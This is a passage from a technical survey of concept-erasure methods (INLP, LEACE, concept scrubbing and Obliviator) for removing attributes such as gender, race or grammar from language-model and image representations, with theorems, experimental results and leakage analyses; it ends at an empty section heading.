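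The difference was even larger on the biographies. With vectors from BERT, a linear classifier could identify gender with 99.3% accuracy, while always guessing the more common gender would give 53.5%. Deleting the one best direction lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.5%. INLP's first deletion lowered it only to 99.0%, and after 100 deletions it was 53.2%. Accuracy on professions fell from 79.1% to 78.9% with the single deletion and to 71.9% with INLP's 100. The gap between women and men only narrowed, from 0.145 to 0.109 with the single deletion and to 0.099 with INLP.

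The same experiments included BERT models trained on the biographies with gradient reversal. By the end of training, the built-in adversaries predicted gender little better than chance, but new classifiers then recovered it with over 99% accuracy. On this test at least, INLP's method of alternately training a classifier and projecting out what it learned was far more reliable than training the model and adversary together.

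One deletion can be enough because, under log loss, a linear predictor has nothing to work with once both groups have the same average vector, a fact that *LEACE* turns into a general method. INLP misses the right direction because it deletes the one that predicts gender best, which is often a different one. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, give an example with just two numbers. Let $S$ be a signal whose sign determines the label, and let $N$ be independent noise of the same size. Suppose each vector is

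$$(S + N,\; N).$$

The best linear classifier subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves $S$. Its weights point along $(1, -1)$. INLP deletes that direction, leaving only the component along $(1, 1)$, which is proportional to $S + 2N$. This still correlates with the label, so a second classifier beats chance and INLP deletes that direction too, leaving nothing. The defender could instead have deleted only the first number, leaving $N$, which is unrelated to the label.

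If the vector had been $(S, N)$, INLP would have needed one round. Both versions contain the same information, because adding or subtracting the second number converts one into the other. The number of rounds therefore depends on both the signal and how the network mixes it with everything else. Jin and colleagues ran a larger test on vectors of eight numbers, where deleting two directions was enough to remove the concept. A procedure that deleted one direction at a time took two rounds when the numbers were unmixed and all eight rounds in each of 200 mixed versions.

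A weaker form of the original claim is true. After INLP has deleted several directions, a fresh classifier can still read gender from the others, so the signal is redundant for a defender who deletes directions this way, though not necessarily for one who chooses them better. Counting INLP rounds is therefore a poor way to measure redundancy before comparing different contests. The stronger reading still appears in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025), which uses INLP to find the bias in models that process images and text, and argues that several correlated directions encode sensitive information in real vectors.

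Unnecessary deletions can also distort research that uses INLP to study what a network relies on. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removed grammatical information from BERT's vectors and measured whether the model became worse at predicting words. INLP used 779 projections to erase 41 types of grammatical relation, and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7%. The same number of random projections reduced accuracy even further, to 4.7%, so the drop under INLP is not evidence that BERT depends on grammar. Mean projection needed only 41 projections and left accuracy at 79.5%. Because 41 random projections had almost no effect, this smaller drop does provide evidence about BERT's use of grammar. The researchers also counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP without mentioning mean projection or LEACE.

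Long runs of linear deletions also seem to add little protection against nonlinear classifiers. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues trained a small neural network on the GloVe vectors after one mean projection, it recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy. The network in the original experiment did slightly better, reaching 85.0% after 35 rounds of INLP. In the 2022 experiments by Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, both a small neural network and an RBF support vector machine exceeded 90% after a single deletion, so the RBF machine's failure in 2020 did not reflect a general weakness of that attack. In newer language models, Avitan and colleagues found in 2026 that a newly trained nonlinear probe still beat chance by about 14 points on average after INLP.

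## LEACE, a closed-form answer to linear adversaries

INLP needs many rounds because the defender learns which direction to delete only from the latest classifier. In their 2023 paper *LEACE*, Nora Belrose and colleagues replaced these rounds with a formula. The method, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), uses the averages and covariances of a set of vectors to compute one change, after which no linear predictor of the concept can beat a constant guess. This ends the arms race with linear adversaries in one step, but only for certain measures of success, on the data used to compute the change, and when the adversary has no related information from elsewhere.

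### The equal-means theorem

The theorem behind LEACE concerns convex losses. A loss is convex if averaging predictions never gives a higher loss than the average of their separate losses. Log loss and squared error are convex, but accuracy isn't, because an answer flips from wrong to right when the prediction crosses a threshold.

For a vector $X$ and a label $Z$, three conditions are equivalent:

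- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- Every class has the same mean vector.
- Every number in the vector has zero covariance with the label.

The last two conditions express the same fact. If $Z_j$ is 1 for members of class $j$ and 0 for everyone else, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z=j)\,\big(E[X_i \mid Z=j] - E[X_i]\big),$$

which is zero exactly when the class average equals the overall average.

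The proof that equal means protect the label takes one line. Let $b + Ax$ be any linear predictor and $L$ a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within class $z$, therefore,

$$E\big[L(b + AX, z) \mid Z=z\big] \;\ge\; L\big(b + A\,E[X \mid Z=z],\, z\big) = L\big(b + A\,E[X],\, z\big).$$

The right-hand side is the loss from always predicting $b + A\,E[X]$. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

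For the other direction, suppose the label $Z$ is 0 or 1 and the loss is log loss. The best constant guess is $p = P(Z=1)$. At that guess, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the predictor's weights is $E[(p - Z)X] = -\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z)$. If any covariance is nonzero, a small change in the corresponding weight lowers the loss, so the constant guess is not the best linear predictor.

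The theorem explains why the mean projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues works in one step, since deleting the difference between two class means makes them equal. It also shows that INLP starts by deleting the wrong direction. For linear regression, Ravfogel and colleagues had proved in 2022 that prediction suffers most from deleting the direction given by each coordinate's covariance with the label. INLP first deletes the weights of the best predictor, which are those covariances corrected for correlations between the coordinates.

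### From the theorem to an eraser

LEACE changes each vector $x$ to $r(x) = Px + b$. If $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the matrix of covariances between the vector and the label, the covariances after the change are $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}$, so the change protects the label exactly when $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. Many choices of $P$ satisfy this, including $P = 0$, which makes every vector identical. LEACE uses the one that minimizes the average squared distance between the old and new vectors.

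The calculation has three steps. It first whitens the vectors, which means subtracting their mean and then rescaling them with a matrix $W = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance of the vector with itself. Whitened vectors vary equally in every direction. It then projects each whitened vector onto the directions that covary with the label, to isolate the part that has to go. Finally, it undoes the whitening for that part and subtracts the result from the original vector:

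$$r(x) = x - W^{-1}\,Q\,W\,(x - E[X]),$$

where $Q$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. (If the vectors don't vary at all in some direction, a pseudoinverse takes the place of each inverse.) With $k$ classes the formula removes at most $k - 1$ directions, so a two-valued label costs one.

An example from *LEACE* shows why the whitening helps. Let $x_1$ and $z$ be independent coin flips, each equal to +1 or −1, and let $x_2 = x_1 + z$. Setting $x_2$ to zero would erase $z$, but with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces $x_2$ with $x_1$, the best estimate of $x_2$ that doesn't involve $z$, which reduces the average squared change to 1. INLP would delete both directions and leave nothing, as in the two-number example of Jin and colleagues.

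The same formula minimizes the squared change for every distance measure that comes from an inner product, so the answer doesn't depend on the coordinate system of the network's representation. Jin and colleagues prove something similar for repeated deletion. The number of rounds is the same in every coordinate system if the defender measures lengths and angles by the covariance of the data and adjusts the classifier's penalty to match. They add that covariance is still a choice of geometry and that using it doesn't reveal a concept's true dimension.

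Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on biographies encoded by BERT. After they deleted one direction, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a profession classifier fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women's and men's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% but also widened the gap to 0.158.

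LEACE deletes fewer directions than INLP, and the difference is larger for concepts with many values. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, LEACE deleted 17 directions. INLP deleted 360 in 20 rounds, after which a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

### Sixteen copies of one signal

Suppose each vector has sixteen numbers, and each number is $0.5z$ plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, where $z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The best classifier adds the numbers and predicts $z$ from the sign of the sum. The sum averages 8 for one class and −8 for the other, with a standard deviation of 4, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

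This signal is very redundant, so much of it survives when a defender deletes individual numbers. If the defender deletes twelve, the sum of the remaining four averages 2 or −2 with a standard deviation of 2, and a classifier is still 84.1% accurate. With only one number left, it is 69.1% accurate.

The difference between the class means, however, is one direction, in which all sixteen numbers rise together. To remove it, LEACE subtracts the average of the sixteen numbers from each of them. If $n_i$ is the noise in number $i$ and $\bar n$ is the average noise, the result is

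$$(0.5z + n_i) - (0.5z + \bar n) = n_i - \bar n.$$

The label has vanished, and every classifier, linear or not, is at 50%.

INLP would also need just one round, because its first classifier would weight the sixteen numbers equally and so find the same direction. The number of rounds can therefore overstate or understate redundancy. In the two-number example it was too high, because INLP took two rounds to remove a signal that one deletion could have removed. Here it is far below the number of places that hold the signal. Counting the directions from which a probe can read the label is also unreliable, because a signal's redundancy depends on what the defender can delete. Here there are at least sixteen such directions, and one deletion removes the label from all of them.

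Large language models show the same discrepancy. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studies how models represent whether an answer is correct. It scores classifiers by AUC, the probability that they rank a random member of one class above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. Across five models, deleting one direction found by the minimax version of linear erasure left AUCs between 0.48 and 0.51, while 32 rounds of INLP left them between 0.58 and 0.75.

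If we add a seventeenth number to the example, with mean 0 for both classes but a variance of 1 for the first class and 4 for the second, LEACE does not change it because it has no covariance with the label. A nonlinear rule can still use this number to predict the class, by guessing the second class whenever the number is further than 1.36 from zero. The rule is right for about 83% of the first class and 50% of the second, or 66% overall.

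A defender could respond by making the variances equal as well. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extend the theorem to polynomial predictors. No quadratic predictor can beat a constant guess when all classes have the same mean and covariance, no cubic predictor can when the third moments also match, and so on. They also derive a quadratic version of LEACE, which equalizes the means and covariances by applying a different transformation to each class.

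Quirke and Belrose then trained image classifiers from scratch on erased images. After ordinary LEACE, every kind of network they tried learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. Quadratic erasure usually slowed simple feedforward networks even more, but two modern architectures ended with a lower loss than on unedited images. They learned slowly for about 16 passes through the data, then their loss dropped sharply. Quirke and Belrose think the erasure added a clue about the label. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so images lie inside a box, and transforming each class differently gives each class a differently shaped box. They also tried one transformation for all classes, which can't add information about the label but leaves some of the quadratic signal in place.

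Belrose and colleagues conjectured from the start that nobody can feasibly edit vectors to stop every nonlinear adversary without destroying the vectors, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, a vector could contain the label in encrypted form.

### Convex loss and accuracy

As the four clusters of points illustrated, a linear adversary scored by accuracy can beat chance despite linear guardedness. The advantage can be much larger than in that example. Suppose one class always has the value 0, and the other has −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. Both means are 0, so no linear predictor improves on a constant guess under any convex loss. But a threshold at −0.5 classifies all of the first class and 90% of the second correctly, so its accuracy is 95% if the classes are equally common.

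The two results are compatible because accuracy counts all mistakes equally, while log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A linear score grows with distance from the threshold, so a predictor that favors the second class at −1 has to favor the first class very strongly at 9, where that is the wrong answer. If the score is the distance from the threshold, the average log loss is 0.93, compared with 0.69 for always answering "fifty-fifty", because the rare, confident mistakes increase the loss more than the frequent correct answers reduce it.

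An adversary would therefore find nothing here with logistic regression but would succeed by trying thresholds directly. The seventeenth number in the earlier example has a mild form of this weakness, because thresholding it at 1.36 gives 58% accuracy.

On real vectors the gap can be tiny. In *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, Sharma and Khattar (2026) applied LEACE to an image network's vectors for pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs. The best linear attack had about 50.8% accuracy on the data used to fit the eraser. But the one-and-nine example shows that the theorem can't guarantee accuracy this low, so a defender who cares about accuracy has to measure it.

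### Erasing a concept at every layer

LEACE erases a concept from one set of vectors, but a language model computes new vectors at each layer, and the nonlinear steps in between can turn information that no linear probe could read into a form that one can. Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. The procedure fits an eraser to the first layer, applies it, passes the erased vectors to the next layer, fits a new eraser there, and continues to the last layer. It fits the erasers in sequence, rather than all on the unedited model, because each erasure changes the vectors at later layers.

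The same 2023 experiments measured how well the language models LLaMA and Pythia still predicted text after part of speech was scrubbed from them. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The control deletes the same number of directions, chosen at random. SAL is an earlier method that also makes the class means equal, but by orthogonal projection without whitening. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

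| Model | Unedited | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

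Random deletions had little effect, so the models depend on the directions that LEACE removed. It is less clear how much of the loss comes from removing part of speech itself. SAL gives the same guarantee but did far more damage, so much of its effect was collateral. LEACE probably caused some collateral damage too, since three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than the frequency baseline, and a model that had lost only the distinction between nouns and verbs could still have used word frequencies.

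LEACE's projection can lengthen some vectors, and during scrubbing the lengths sometimes grew over many layers until the model's output was no longer a number. The researchers fixed this by blending LEACE with SAL whenever the total variance would otherwise have increased. Any such blend still makes the class means equal.

A more recent test found less collateral damage in a small model. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a model with three encoder and three decoder layers to translate simple English sentences into Japanese. They then found a part of the network that translated exactly right 91.4% of sentences with a structure missing from the training data. Scrubbing information about phrase boundaries lowered that share to almost zero.

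As a control, they trained a linear probe to translate individual content words, which doesn't require grammar. The share of sentences in which the probe got every content word right fell only from 90.1% to 88.8% in the full model, and from 87.9% to 83.8% in the part that handled new structures. To check that the grammar was gone, they also trained a linear probe to label every word in a sentence. In nearly all conditions it never got a whole sentence right, and its best result was 9.7%. This check is lenient on the defender, because a probe could label most words correctly and still miss one in every sentence.

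### Fitting data and new data

LEACE makes the class means equal in the sample used to fit it. Another sample from the same source will have slightly different means, so a little of the signal comes back. Sharma and Khattar's linear attack reached 50.8% on the fitting data and between 58.5% and 59.8% on new images.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* estimates how large this remainder should be. For vectors of $d$ numbers, and $n$ fitting examples of which a share $p$ belongs to one class, the squared distance left between the class means is about

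$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)},$$

in units of the variance within a class. Sharma and Khattar's main experiments used vectors of 512 numbers and 4,000 fitting images, half from each class. The formula then gives a distance of about 0.71 standard deviations, from which an ideal linear classifier would get 64% accuracy. A real attacker should do somewhat worse, because it has to estimate the leftover direction from its own data, so the measured figures look about right. The remainder doesn't depend on how strong the signal originally was, and it shrinks as the defender collects more examples.

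Testing the eraser on its own fitting data can therefore make it look better than it is. It can also produce scores below chance. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, proves that if mean projection is applied to a dataset and a single example is then held out and assigned to the class with the nearer mean, the answer is never correct, apart from exact ties. For example, if both class means are 0 and one class consists of the values −1 and +1, holding out the +1 moves the mean of its class to −1, so the +1 is closer to the mean of the other class.

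In Johansson's experiments with INLP, each erased example also tended to lie near examples with the opposite label. An algorithm that grouped dissimilar examples together could often recover the original labels perfectly, especially when the vectors had many more dimensions than there were examples. This worked even when the data was originally random noise unrelated to the labels. An owner who wants to publish an erased dataset should therefore fit the eraser on separate examples.

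Rounding errors can also leave a trace of the label. When Sharma and Khattar fitted LEACE in single precision, a probe trained by gradient descent was right only 51% of the time, but one that solved directly for the best weights was right 83% to 96% of the time. The eraser had left a very faint but consistent trace, which the direct solution amplified. The trace disappeared in double precision, and also in formats coarser than single precision, whose larger rounding errors scrambled it. Sharma and Khattar recommend fitting erasers in double precision and testing them with the direct method.

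### Leakage among people with the same diagnosis

An adversary may already know something related to the concept. In November 2026, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* examined this with chest X-rays. In its scenario, a hospital wants to share vectors computed from the images so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients have a chest tube. The tube treats the condition, so about 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the images without a tube.

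Anyone who knows the diagnosis can already guess at the tube. The hospital can't prevent that, but it may want the vectors to add nothing further. LEACE can't achieve this while keeping the diagnosis linearly readable. Let $s$ be a linear score that averages $g_1$ for patients with a pneumothorax and $g_0$ for those without, regardless of whether they have a tube. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares with a pneumothorax among patients with and without a tube. Then

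$$E[s \mid \text{tube}] - E[s \mid \text{no tube}] = (\pi_1 - \pi_0)(g_1 - g_0).$$

LEACE makes the left side zero. Since 0.88 and 0.11 differ, $g_1$ must equal $g_0$, so the score carries no linear information about the diagnosis. Any linear score that still detects the diagnosis must therefore differ, on average, between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis. Conditional leakage is the paper's term for what the vectors reveal among patients with the same diagnosis.

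The researchers tested this on 19,237 X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis itself is no help, an attacker could still detect tubes after LEACE with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. A linear attacker reached 0.606. Across all patients, an attacker who saw only the vectors reached 0.804. This is lower than the 0.886 from knowing only the diagnosis, so comparing those two figures would wrongly suggest that the vectors were safe to release. LEACE also hurt performance on the intended task. The AUC for detecting pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731 with a linear probe, but by only 0.021 with a small neural network.

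They proposed a variant that makes the means equal within each diagnosis but lets them differ overall. It restored the linear probe for pneumothorax to 0.865 but left about as much conditional leakage as LEACE (0.767). On new patients the linear attacker still reached 0.624, probably because the fitting data contained only about 100 images with a tube and no pneumothorax. When they fitted both erasers on the vectors to be released, the linear attacker fell to chance after the variant (0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups) but not after LEACE (0.564 and 0.530). More data would therefore help the variant against linear attackers, but LEACE would still leak, and neither stops nonlinear attackers.

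Another defense made a patient's tube status easier to detect. It subtracts from each vector whatever a regression on tube status predicts, including the part that reflects the diagnosis. Within diagnosis groups, a small neural network's AUC for detecting tube status rose from 0.877 on the original vectors to 0.944. Like the quadratic erasure that backfired on images, this method changes each example according to its label, which can reintroduce information about the label.

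The pattern also appears in celebrity photographs. Across 85 pairs of attributes and four image encoders, at least 91.5% of the conditional leakage survived LEACE on average. The variant preserved the intended task better mainly for strongly associated pairs, and its advantage across all 85 pairs did not meet the paper's threshold for statistical significance. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trains separate linear probes within each task class on several datasets. On the biographies, most erasure methods passed the overall linear test but still leaked heavily within classes.

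Stronger erasure of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Suppose the diagnosis and the tube were independent coin flips, and the vector recorded only whether they matched. The vector would be statistically independent of the tube, so no adversary could learn anything about the tube from the vector alone, however much computing power it had. But anyone who also knew the diagnosis could work out the tube with certainty.

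## Obliviator and the attempt to stop nonlinear adversaries

LEACE defeats linear adversaries by giving every class the same average vector. A nonlinear adversary can still use other differences between the classes, such as how widely the vectors spread or how two coordinates vary together. One possible defense is to compute those quantities, add them to the vector as extra coordinates, and apply linear erasure to the longer vector. In the four-cluster example, adding the product of the two coordinates as a third makes gender linearly readable, so a linear method can erase it.

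### Linear erasure in a richer space

Kernels let a defender do this with a great many coordinates at once. A kernel is a similarity score $k(x, x')$ that equals the inner product of two longer feature vectors, $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$. For vectors of two numbers, the kernel $(x \cdot x' + 1)^2$ corresponds to six features: a constant, the two numbers, their squares and their product. The Gaussian kernel,

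$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

corresponds to infinitely many features. A linear classifier needs only their inner products, so nobody has to write them out.

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied the minimax version of linear erasure to kernel feature spaces. In this version, the defender deletes the one direction whose removal most hurts the best classifier. Since most applications need ordinary vectors, they then trained a network to change each original vector so that its features roughly matched those left after the deletion.

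They tested the method on GloVe word vectors. Before erasure, classifiers with any of the kernels could predict gender from the vectors with over 99% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy after erasure. In the last three columns, the attacker used a different kind of classifier from the defender, or the same kernel with different settings.

| Defender's kernel | Attacker with the same kernel and settings | Polynomial attacker | Gaussian attacker | Small neural network |
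|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Equal mix of all kernels | 49% | 98% | 96% | 97% |

The defense weakened the attacker it was designed to stop, though not always to chance accuracy, and did not protect against these other attackers. A neural network with one hidden layer predicted gender just as well after erasure with a Gaussian kernel as after purely linear erasure. The defense also reduced accuracy on the main task only slightly, which fits with how little it removed. In a test on biographies with the Gaussian kernel, profession accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.2%.

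A small example shows how a signal can survive. Suppose each vector is a single number $x$. In one group, $x$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability. In the other, it is 0 half the time and otherwise $-\sqrt{2}$ or $+\sqrt{2}$ with equal probability. Both groups have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, so there is nothing for a linear method to remove, even if the defender adds $x^2$ as a coordinate. Yet checking whether $x^2$ equals 1 tells the groups apart without error.

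Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that linear erasure in a feature space stops only adversaries that are linear in that space, because an attacker can apply another nonlinear function to the same features. They therefore designed their method, Obliviator, which they presented at NeurIPS 2025, to make the vectors statistically independent of the concept, so that no function of them helps an attacker recover it.

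### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

To train toward independence, a defender needs a measure of dependence. Obliviator uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which extends ordinary covariance.

The covariance of two numbers $a$ and $b$ is $E[(a - E[a])(b - E[b])]$. It is positive if they tend to be high together, and zero if they have no linear relationship. For a vector $X$ and a concept label $Z$, one can square the covariance of each coordinate of $X$ with $Z$ and add up the results. The total is zero exactly when the vectors are linearly guarded in the sense of LEACE, so it does not detect gender in the four clusters.

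To catch nonlinear relationships, replace $X$ and $Z$ with functions of them. The two are independent exactly when $f(X)$ and $g(Z)$ have zero covariance for every pair of bounded continuous functions, as *Discussion of: Brownian distance covariance* (2010) explains. With a finite sample this test would always fail, because some sufficiently jagged function matches the labels by accident. HSIC therefore draws its functions from the feature spaces of two kernels and limits their size, which favors smooth functions. If $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the feature maps, then

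$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z) = \Big\| E\big[(\phi(X) - E[\phi(X)]) \otimes (\psi(Z) - E[\psi(Z)])\big] \Big\|_{\mathrm{HS}}^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every feature of $X$ by every feature of $Z$, so the expectation is a covariance matrix, possibly of infinite size. The squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm is the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Each singular value $\sigma_i$ is the covariance between one matched pair of functions.

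The estimate from $n$ examples needs only the kernels. Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between the vectors, with $K_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j)$, and let $L$ be the matrix of similarities between their labels. The matrix $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, subtracts averages. Then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH).$$

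The result is large when examples with similar vectors also tend to have similar labels.

Take the four clusters as four points, label them +1 and −1, and let the similarity of two labels be their product. With the linear kernel $x \cdot x'$, the formula gives exactly 0. With a Gaussian kernel and $\sigma = 1$, points with different labels have a similarity of $e^{-2}$, and distinct points with the same label have a similarity of $e^{-4}$. The formula then gives

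$$\frac{4 + 4e^{-4} - 8e^{-2}}{16} \approx 0.19,$$

so the Gaussian kernel detects the gender signal that the linear one misses.

A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different average feature vectors. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) lists the Gaussian and Laplace kernels as characteristic at any width and the linear kernel as not characteristic. Gretton (2015), in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test*, showed that if the kernels for $X$ and $Z$ are each characteristic on their own, the true HSIC is zero only if $X$ and $Z$ are independent. With such kernels, a true HSIC of zero would mean that an adversary who has only the vectors can learn nothing about $Z$ from them, whatever function or computing power the adversary uses.

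An HSIC close to zero guarantees much less. If the four points move ten times closer to the origin and the kernel stays the same, HSIC falls from 0.19 to about 0.0001, but an attacker can still read gender exactly as well as before by multiplying the coordinates by ten. Methods that minimize HSIC therefore have to fix the scale of the vectors.

### Obliviator's two steps

Obliviator works in repeated cycles of two steps. Let $X$ be the original vectors, $X_i$ the vectors at the start of cycle $i$, and $R$ the output of the encoder that the first step trains, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. The encoder minimizes

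$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(R, Z) - \tau_x\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(R, X) - \tau_i\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(R, X_i) - \tau_y\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(R, Y).$$

The first term pushes the concept $Z$ out of $R$. The others are meant to keep $R$ related to the original vectors, to the current ones and, if the defender has them, to the labels $Y$ of an intended task such as predicting professions. The weights $\tau$ set the strength of each of these terms. In runs with task labels, $\tau_y$ was 4 and the other two were 0.05 or less, so the task dominated what the encoder preserved.

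Obliviator uses the HSIC formula to recompute the covariances for a whole space of functions at every training step. It doesn't use an adversary network, so the encoder can't succeed just by changing faster than such a network can adapt.

The second step, realignment, looks for functions of $R$ that maximize covariance with $X$, $X_i$ and $Y$ but have zero estimated covariance with every function of $Z$ in the kernel's space. Obliviator solves this exactly by restricting the search to the nullspace of the covariance between the features of $R$ and those of $Z$, then solving an eigenvalue problem there. It keeps the functions with large enough eigenvalues, and their values form the vector $X_{i+1}$ for the next cycle. Realignment is thus a form of kernel erasure, but the next cycle tries to remove any nonlinear signal it leaves.

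Akbari and colleagues include realignment because HSIC sums many kinds of dependence into one number. An encoder trained to remove gender may discard a weak but useful signal, since losing it barely changes the total. Realignment makes such signals more prominent before the next encoder is trained.

Training just one encoder, without the cycles and realignment, did not achieve full erasure. The accuracy of gender and profession classifiers fell at first, then leveled off and oscillated, whether the encoder had one hidden layer or four.

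This procedure departs from the theorem about characteristic kernels in two ways. The defender has only a sample, and the full matrix $K$ for hundreds of thousands of biographies would be too large to compute, so Akbari and colleagues approximated the Gaussian kernel with random Fourier features, a finite set of waves with random frequencies. They used 2,500 or 6,000 features in the first cycle and 1,500 later. Different distributions can have the same averages over any such finite set, so the approximate kernel is not characteristic, and even a value of exactly zero in this calculation would not prove independence.

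### Obliviator against ten probes

The experiments tested erasing gender from vectors for biographies and race from vectors for two collections of tweets. The intended tasks were predicting profession, sentiment and mentions of other users. The vectors came from BERT, GPT-2, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. For each erasure, the researchers trained ten new attackers and reported the highest accuracy. Seven were Gaussian support vector machines with different settings, and three were neural networks with two hidden layers and different random starts.

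The Obliviator paper compares its method with five earlier defenses. INLP is linear, kSAL is a kernel version of the linear method SAL, and AdS trains an encoder against an adversary. FaRM trains a network to spread apart the vectors within each group, so that the groups mix, and KRaM is a kernel version of FaRM.

In one set of runs, BERT was first fine-tuned on the intended task, and Obliviator also used the task labels during erasure. With the best earlier method, attackers still scored 12 points above chance for race in the mention data, 13 for race in the sentiment data and 14 for gender. In another set, BERT was not fine-tuned and Obliviator had no task labels. The corresponding gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points. Obliviator brought attackers close to chance in all six cases and kept more task accuracy than the other methods at every level of erasure.

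Akbari and colleagues then attacked the biographies with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and a neural network with five hidden layers. None of these attackers did better than the original ten. The neural network's accuracy fell to near chance even on its own training examples, so it could not memorize them. This is better evidence of erasure than a single probe failing on new data.

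The same paper's test with a single encoder shows that probes can miss information that is still present. Neural networks scored at chance on the encoder's output, while one support vector machine predicted gender with about 80% accuracy. After realignment reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The encoder's output had still contained gender information, but in a form that the networks had trouble learning.

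The task labels made the greatest difference on the tweets. Obliviator removed race with almost no loss of sentiment or mention accuracy when it used the labels, and with a more noticeable loss when it didn't. The labels mattered less for biographies encoded by unmodified BERT. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the vectors encode 28 professions more strongly than a yes-or-no label, so the terms for $X$ and $X_i$ already preserve the profession information fairly well. Toward the end of erasure, however, profession accuracy was clearly higher in the runs with labels.

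This measures damage to only one control concept, and in the runs with labels, it is the concept the defender told Obliviator to preserve. At one point with fine-tuned BERT, attackers could identify gender with 60% accuracy and professions with about 85%, but each vector had shrunk from 768 numbers to three. Three numbers can separate professions, but they probably retain little else about a person's biography. Avitan and colleagues also point out that an edited vector must have as many numbers as the original before anyone can put it back into a running model.

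Obliviator spends most of its running time removing the last few percentage points of gender-prediction accuracy above chance. With unmodified BERT and no task labels, it took 22 seconds to lower accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance. With fine-tuned BERT, lowering it from 63% to chance took about 70 minutes.

As with INLP, the amount of task accuracy lost for those points depends on how closely the concept is related to the task. The next table shows sentiment accuracy on the same kind of DeepMoji test when Obliviator runs without task labels. Each column heading gives the African-American share of happy tweets.

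| Accuracy of race attackers | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Reducing the attackers' accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point when race and sentiment were unrelated, and by more than 14 points in the most skewed version of the data. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. But some loss is unavoidable whenever race and sentiment are related in the data, because a vector that is independent of race cannot fully determine a label that depends on race.

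### Density matching

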